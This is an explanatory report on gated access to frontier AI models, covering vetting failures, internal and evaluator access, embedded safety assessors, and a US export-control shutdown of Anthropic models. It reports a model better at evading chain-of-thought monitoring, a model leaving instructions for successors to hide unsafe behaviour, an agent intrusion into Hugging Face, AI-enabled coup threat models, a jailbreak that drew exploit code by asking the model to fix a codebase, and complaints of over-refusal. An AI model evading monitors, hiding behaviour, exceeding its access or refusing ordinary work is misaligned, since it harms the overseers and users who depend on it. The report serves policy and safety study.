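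Approved accounts can also be stolen. The original check approves 9,481 legitimate users. If thieves take over one in every thousand of those accounts within a year, they will control about nine, compared with the two malicious applicants the check approved. Even a perfect check would not prevent these thefts, because the account owners were honest when they applied.

OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key as well as a verified identity. The ID check establishes who should have the account, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to log in. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that AI companies monitor their own staff continuously, with new background checks at intervals or when someone's access changes significantly. The same reasoning applies to customers, who can change jobs, be bribed or lose control of a laptop.

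When an organisation applies, one approval can cover many people. Anthropic lets an approved organisation add users without a new application, up to its tier's limit. In the two higher tiers, added users must belong to the team named in the application, and the organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. Anthropic then relies on the organisation's vetting as well as its own.

### How vetting has failed in practice

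Account theft is the best-documented failure. Anthropic's investigators found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A separate hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. These attackers used Claude models outside the restricted tier, but the method would work against any approved account whose key someone could copy.

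Some criminals specifically seek restricted models. One Russian-speaking operation attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed, according to Anthropic.

PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview just as Anthropic announced its limited release in April. Bloomberg's unnamed source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had used the model for purposes other than cybersecurity. These people were not approved applicants, so a stricter application form would not have kept them out.

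Identity checks can fail even when the documents are genuine. The attackers who wanted the unreleased Claude model sent people to fake verification pages, which passed their details to a real identity check at another online service. When a victim completed the check, the attackers captured the verified session and the documents. They also used automation to get past identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and kept the verified accounts for later use.

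Banks must also decide which customers to trust. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likens Anthropic's programme to "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to verify who a customer is and understand what they do. Helton notes that US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with the money, and that deliberate ignorance was no defence. This explains why a bank would take its checks seriously, but it doesn't show how many criminals the checks stop or how many honest customers they exclude. An AI company would need both figures to adopt the method with confidence.

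Companies also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts in Daybreak Blue, its lower trusted tier. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct.

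Vetting is harder in biology than in cybersecurity because applicants may be exactly who they claim to be. Anthropic's report includes five cases of working scientists whose research could help develop either medicines or weapons. One, apparently from a credible institution, spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic withheld the names partly because it was uncertain about the researchers' aims. The company still banned accounts, in several cases because users had evaded its regional restrictions, which is easier to prove than intent.

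Even scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Any of them could have passed an identity check and described their research honestly. Controls on biological materials face the same difficulty, and these cases don't establish an error rate for those controls either.

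Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities, because filters can't reliably detect intent in a technical question. The cases support the point about filters better than the conclusion about programmes. A programme would add information about users and their institutions, but in these cases the institution was often part of why the work was hard to judge. Monitoring users after admission and keeping banned users out would each matter at least as much as the application. The operator of a platform that resold Claude to virologists regained access within days of a ban and later used subscriptions under new identities.

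Abuse by properly vetted users is harder to find. Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only misuse case it reported involving them was illicit distillation. This is encouraging, but it covers only what the company detected. It is also weak evidence about how well Anthropic vets applicants, because the public could use Fable 5 without being vetted, and Mythos was mostly limited to invited organisations until October, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced tiers that security teams could apply to join.

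Vetting can also correct a filter's mistakes quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved them for its verification programme that afternoon. The case shows why a defender might prefer an identity check to a filter that treats everyone alike, though one quick approval can't establish how accurate the programme is.

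### Competition and exclusion

The applicants a real programme wrongly refuses will tend to be those with the least paperwork, which is one reason critics say that selective access lets AI companies pick the winners among security firms. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because competitive advantage in cybersecurity, which used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to their models. It added that selective access lets the two companies restrict dangerous tools to defenders while still making money from them, at a time when both were considering going public.

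The launch partners for GPT-5.5-Cyber included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which all sell security products and compete with firms that weren't on the list. A vendor with many customers can spread the benefits of a restricted model quickly, so the selection doesn't prove favouritism. But choosing partners for their reach also rewards firms that are already large. It is unclear how much this distorts the market. In June, Axios still treated it as an open question whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match.

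Smaller firms face a longer list of requirements. An established testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a single proof, such as an accreditation or a recent CVE credit. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a client reference or similar document from the past 12 months. Anthropic deserves some credit for providing this route. Still, a start-up with excellent testers and none of the listed proofs must wait a year while competing for clients against firms with better tools.

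Independent researchers have fewer options, for reasons that have little to do with whether they are honest. Anthropic limits them to Defense Access, its lowest tier, so a freelancer who does authorised break-in tests can't apply for the tier designed for that work. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware key, and accepts only some makes of key. Members of a small company's ChatGPT workspace must meet the same requirements as individuals, but OpenAI doesn't offer the necessary security setting on every company account.

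Poorer countries may lose out for several reasons. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so even strong applicants in some countries can't be approved. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* describes an expanded programme that still left out most of the world. Anthropic also prefers organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. This puts small countries at a disadvantage, because an attack on a country's only power company might affect everyone there and still fall far below that number. Defenders in these countries benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but they can't use Mythos to search their own systems, which foreign partners have little reason to examine.

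OpenAI replies that its objective criteria are meant to admit legitimate defenders of every size. The News International's *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos* reports that the company also promised support for the wider security community, including a $10 million grant programme. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI describes tiers ranging from ordinary users securing their own code to organisations that can protect others.

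Anthropic has tried to spread the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving everyone the model. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 was available in its own security product and would soon be available in partners' tools. It also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. A small water company can benefit from these security tools without hiring anyone who could pass the Red Team checks. But the arrangement may strengthen a small security firm's competitors, because partners can now sell something the firm can't build.

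Open applications answer the kingmaker charge better, because firms can read the criteria, see what they lack and try to obtain it. But published criteria can still favour large firms. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem among the factors it considers, alongside identity, risk and intended use. A trustworthy two-person firm can score badly on that factor because it measures how useful an applicant is.

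## Access to unreleased models for staff and outside evaluators

A security firm can apply only for models that an AI company has decided to offer. The company's own staff get them earlier. OpenAI was evaluating Astra weeks before any customer could use it, and staff may also work with versions without safeguards. The most capable model at a given time is therefore often available only to its developer. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own models, for example to write code or help train a successor.

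### Limits on staff access

Three permissions matter most inside an AI company. An employee who can copy or change the weights could steal the model or tamper with the version everyone else uses. One who can use the model without safeguards can get help that the company denies to all customers. One who can use large amounts of computing can run many copies at once. With a tenth of the company's servers, a person could have an unrestricted model do the work of a large staff, rather than that of the one very good assistant a single server provides.

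A company that grants these permissions separately makes it harder for one employee to do serious damage. Logs help it find out who did what. For the most sensitive actions, such as moving the weights to another system, it can require a second person's approval, so a dishonest employee would have to recruit or deceive a colleague.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends similar controls for outside evaluators. The report, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, suggests hardware security keys, logged sessions, credentials that expire automatically, and secure enclaves, which protect the weights while someone works with them. It also cites a 2025 case in which the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software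 that Google uses to train AI models. Someone with that knowledge might help a rival build a similar model without access to the weights.

Approval requirements and access logs are weaker controls on a company's leaders than on its other staff. A chief executive may employ both the person who approves a request and the person who reads the logs. A second approval limits the chief executive only if it comes from someone who can safely refuse.

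### What companies disclose about internal use

OpenAI has announced limits on its own use of two unreleased models. In July 2026 it restricted internal use of a long-horizon model, which can work on a task for a long time. In August, when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a second model, Astra, it paused the internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Such pauses slow a company's research, and customers would not have noticed if OpenAI had carried on. But OpenAI itself decided when its controls were good enough.

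OpenAI reported that its controls on internal use of the later GPT-6.2 models were similar to those on external use, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger thezvi. Outsiders can't learn from such a general statement how many employees can switch the controls off. OpenAI also reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works. A company that relies on this monitoring may therefore miss some of what its models do internally.

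Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This leaves time to test the model before it starts to influence other work. How much the wait helps depends on what Anthropic tests in those two weeks and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

### How exclusive access could concentrate power

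Who controls internal access also matters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group with sole control of very capable AI, whether heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies, could use it to seize power. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company using its models internally to speed up its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else before outsiders noticed.

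Together, the two arguments rest on five premises:

1. AI systems will become good enough at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to help a small group take power.
2. A few people will control the best systems before anyone else has comparable ones.
3. These systems will do work that now takes many people, so leaders will no longer depend on staff, officials or soldiers who might refuse.
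4. The systems will obey those leaders, either openly or through loyalties hidden in training.
5. Nobody outside will notice in time to stop them.

If all five hold, a few leaders could gain power that no court, electorate or rival could check.

The evidence on capabilities is strongest for hacking. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Such a model would be useful in a coup, but a group that takes over a country also needs people to obey it afterwards, and cybersecurity tests don't measure whether they would.

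Exclusive control is harder to establish, because the leading companies have stayed close in capability and open-weight models are not far behind. A rival with a similar model can warn others and help defend them. The reply is that automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model released by OpenAI to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Releasing it gave outsiders some of that capability too. The argument would be much stronger if a company kept such a model to itself for a year and used it to build the next one.

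Leaders still depend on many people who can object, resign or warn the public. This limits what leaders can do, but people who take these steps may suffer for it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately. Whether or not the firings were justified, he expects them to discourage others from speaking to outsiders. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would know enough to warn others.

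Someone plotting a coup would also need models that reliably obey, which developers can't yet guarantee. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Relying on such a model would be risky. But this objection weakens as alignment research succeeds, because a model that does whatever its developer wants will also obey a developer with bad intentions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to look for hidden loyalties.

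Their proposals also conflict with ordinary security advice, which is to give as few people as possible access to a company's best model so that it isn't stolen. Several independent groups should have access to the model's capabilities to prevent a takeover by insiders. A company can partly meet both aims by keeping the weights on its own secure systems while letting more people use the model and inspect the logs. Whether anyone outside the company would notice misuse still depends on what outsiders can see.

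### What outside evaluators need to see

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. What such tests can find depends on how much access evaluators have. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts, read the answers and see basic documentation. Grey-box access adds partial information about the model's internal workings, and may let the evaluator train it further on new data. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and detailed records of how the developer built the model.

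Deeper access allows better tests but gives a thief or a careless evaluator more to misuse. RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates each combination of access type and security risk as low, medium or high, covering eight risks. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that type of access. The table lists only the high ratings.

| Type of access | What the evaluator can see or change | Risks rated high |
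|---|---|---|
| Queries | Answers and, at deeper levels, raw reasoning | Jailbreaks |
| Reading the model's internals | Weights and internal activity | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Weights and safety controls | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access that outlasts its permission |
| Configuration | Standing instructions and settings | None |
| Training data | Data and methods used to build the model | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities, accidental exposure |
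| Evaluation data and results | Test results and known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools | Code execution and network access | Access that outlasts its permission |
| Computing infrastructure | Servers and networks | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts its permission |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model is the riskiest type of access, while queries and evaluation results carry the least risk overall. The project was supported by Google and drew on 39 experts, some from frontier AI companies. The ratings are expert judgements that the report calls indicative, so they are more useful for choosing precautions than for deciding whether a particular evaluator should get access. For instance, an evaluator who needs to read the weights could do so on a machine that doesn't allow exports.

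The matrix has no row for talking to employees or reading their messages, which an evaluator may need in order to judge a company as well as a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to a warning. Some of the worst risks may also arise during internal deployment, long before release, such as a model trying to corrupt its successor. Apollo's main example is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught it because the problem arose much earlier in development.

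Time also limits what evaluators can find. After that intrusion, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

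On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. The company linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

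The four agreements cover different work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | Main task | Terms |
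|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and approved employees |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Free to set its priorities within one training run; a broader check of monitoring still under discussion |
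| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. thezvi compares it to contract work. Improving a company's models is useful, but it is different from judging whether the company is safe. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

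The assessors' access is also much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it harder for a worried employee to point out something the assessors have missed.

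In October, METR had said that evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models should have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covered less than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. Apollo needs that confirmation before it publishes anything based on a conversation with an employee, unless it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

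Security is a good reason for some of these rules. Training data and unreleased models are valuable, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's team works on OpenAI's own equipment, which makes theft harder. But if the equipment already protects the data, the risk of theft doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose which employees speak to assessors. Employees can reveal trade secrets in conversation, but a confidentiality agreement would deal with much of that risk without giving OpenAI so much influence over what assessors hear.

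### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) asks whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to do so merely because the information would look bad.

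By 4 December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. According to EconoTimes, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more, Infobae reported. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating.

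Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the dispute is about a firm limit and how much is about the order in which OpenAI grants access. OpenAI had always described the assessment as having two stages, but Meinke's complaint still matters if he is right about the scope. Records from one part of one model's training could show whether that training rewarded subversion, but not what other models did later, when employees used them for real work. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

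Apollo can at least publish that result, because its agreement lets it explain the conditions of its work, including questions it couldn't assess, and describe how any redactions affect its findings. If evaluators couldn't answer a question because they didn't see the records, a report that says so is more useful than a reassuring one based on the same evidence.

The pilot also leaves most of the concentration-of-power argument untested. All four assessments focus on models or on the tests and monitors around them. As thezvi notes, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nor does any have the stated task of finding out whether executives are using an unreleased model for purposes they would rather hide. Assessors might find such use in the logs, but only for the models and periods they are allowed to examine.

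### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic was the first to commit to embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and Altman responded in September by pledging the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's published terms fall short of that. Transluce said its pilot did not offer comparable access, and three former OpenAI safety researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Anthropic's commitment is therefore stronger as written, but its value depends on the same details that caused trouble at OpenAI. Evaluators would need to follow a model from training into internal use, speak to employees the company hasn't selected, and publish findings it dislikes. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written a second essay about pacing frontier development, describing steps Anthropic has taken on its own towards the legislation he wants. Until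 a law requires such audits, evaluators at either company will have to negotiate access with the company they are evaluating.

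## Export controls as a way to cut off a model

Customers and evaluators have to accept the access an AI company offers, but a government can overrule the company. A government switch is any legal power that lets a state order access to a model to be cut off, for some users or for all. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used one to bar Anthropic from letting foreigners use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

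### What the law controls

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence before controlled items or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides this authority for most civilian technology. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the Act directs the president to control exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations.

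A company may need a licence because its product is on a control list, or because of who might receive the product and what they might do with it. In the second case, BIS can act without making a public rule by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A broader public restriction often follows.

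The letter to Anthropic relied on a section of the regulations about military intelligence. That section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Venezuela or several other named countries, or support their weapons and equipment. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement comes close to a ban. The letter also cited a provision of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

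Export law can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If someone releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, a company in Seattle that gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa has exported the code to Canada. The rule no longer applies to her if she becomes a permanent resident, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

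The Act gives courts little power to review export-control decisions. Normally, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to invite comments on new rules and lets people challenge agency decisions in court. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from both requirements, with two exceptions. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, concluded that this exemption made licensing decisions final and unreviewable. Courts sometimes still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the authority granted by a statute, but a judge who considers only those claims might never examine whether the evidence justified the order.

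### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris uses Claude, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Whether that use counts as an export depends on what the government thinks the user has received. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets for an export control.

| Target | Whom a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
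|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mainly the developer's own foreign staff | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | A ban on all use makes sense only if the model's filters are inadequate |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

Commerce chose the third target, where its authority is weakest. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the software industry has relied on. They treat remote use of software as outside export controls if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked the power, although lawmakers sometimes pass bills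 to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

The rule on deemed exports raises a similar problem because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

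The government could reply that answers reveal more than they seem to, because a rival can use them for distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from its definition of a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. The essay argues that a chat with Claude likewise shouldn't count as a release just because its answers could be used for distillation.

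Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. That reading could support an order against particular outputs. But Commerce's letter named the models as the controlled items and didn't identify the items the models would help anyone make. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

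### Amazon's warning

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. The US government had been one of the outside testers of Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed person close to Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute, told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

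Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude through AWS. It stood to lose money if the government acted, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm or deny Jassy's role when a member of Congress asked him in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes Kessler as saying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

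Officials apparently tried persuasion first. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report of similar requests. Anthropic mentioned no such request in either of its June statements. On 12 June, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which may explain why it was unwilling to withdraw a product it had just launched.

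### The order of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would last until BIS revised or rescinded it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

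News agencies described Lutnick's reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters story carried in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The two accounts are compatible because Lutnick named the risk that the regulation requires but didn't explain what made it likely or how military intelligence would use the models.

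Anthropic couldn't obey the order as written without cutting off Americans too. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

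Checking each account holder's passport would not have solved the problem because, as Greenberg Traurig notes, many people reach a model through software that sends requests on their behalf. The water company's engineer, for example, uses Fable 5 through a security product and a cloud service, whose providers may not have asked where she is from. A business with foreign staff would need to know which of its tools use the model, including any that switch to the newest model automatically, and which employees use those tools.

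The restrictions quickly drew opposition. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position and asking the administration to lift the restrictions (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had tested the model, whether others had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain permission (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

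### From partial permission to public return

By 15 June Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials at the Commerce Department. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. More than 100 US companies and government agencies could use the model again, and so could Anthropic's foreign staff.

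Lutnick gave slightly more explanation this time. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and decided that appropriate safeguards were in place. He cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he also reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed.

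He didn't mention any change for Fable 5. So for a few days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public couldn't use Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if the government trusted the organisations on its list, since a jailbreak matters less when the user already has permission to do what the safeguard blocks. But Americans outside the list couldn't use Fable 5 either, even though the order had never forbidden Anthropic to serve them.

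Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to outside cloud services later. Anthropic had so far restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government about the other members of Project Glasswing. Officials continued to influence who received Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

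### How serious the jailbreak was

Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no ability specific to Mythos. It tested this by giving the same tasks to older and weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

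If these results are right, the order denied foreign intelligence services very little of what Amazon's report had shown, because they could have used Kimi for the same tasks. But Anthropic ran the comparison and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The test also covered only the tasks in the report, so it can't rule out that a skilled attacker could have developed the technique into something worse. UK testers had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch, so officials had a reason to worry about what might come next.

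Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker has to get through this safety margin before reaching anything dangerous. Fable 5's margin was the largest Anthropic had used. By its account, Amazon's researchers used the jailbreak to get into the margin and obtained routine defensive work. This is plausible, but it means an outsider can't judge how serious a jailbreak is just from hearing that someone bypassed a safeguard.

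After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging such cases, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since asking a model to fix a codebase takes little skill. Officials and Anthropic could have disagreed in good faith about the same report if the officials cared most about how easy the bypass was and Anthropic cared most about what it produced.

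The government's own testers seem to have been less alarmed than Lutnick. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is only Anthropic's account, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But when members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was the part of the department that assesses models. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to see which technical finding supported a worldwide ban.

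### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions. These complaints are anecdotal, and the classifier may not explain the biology refusals, since it was aimed at cybersecurity.

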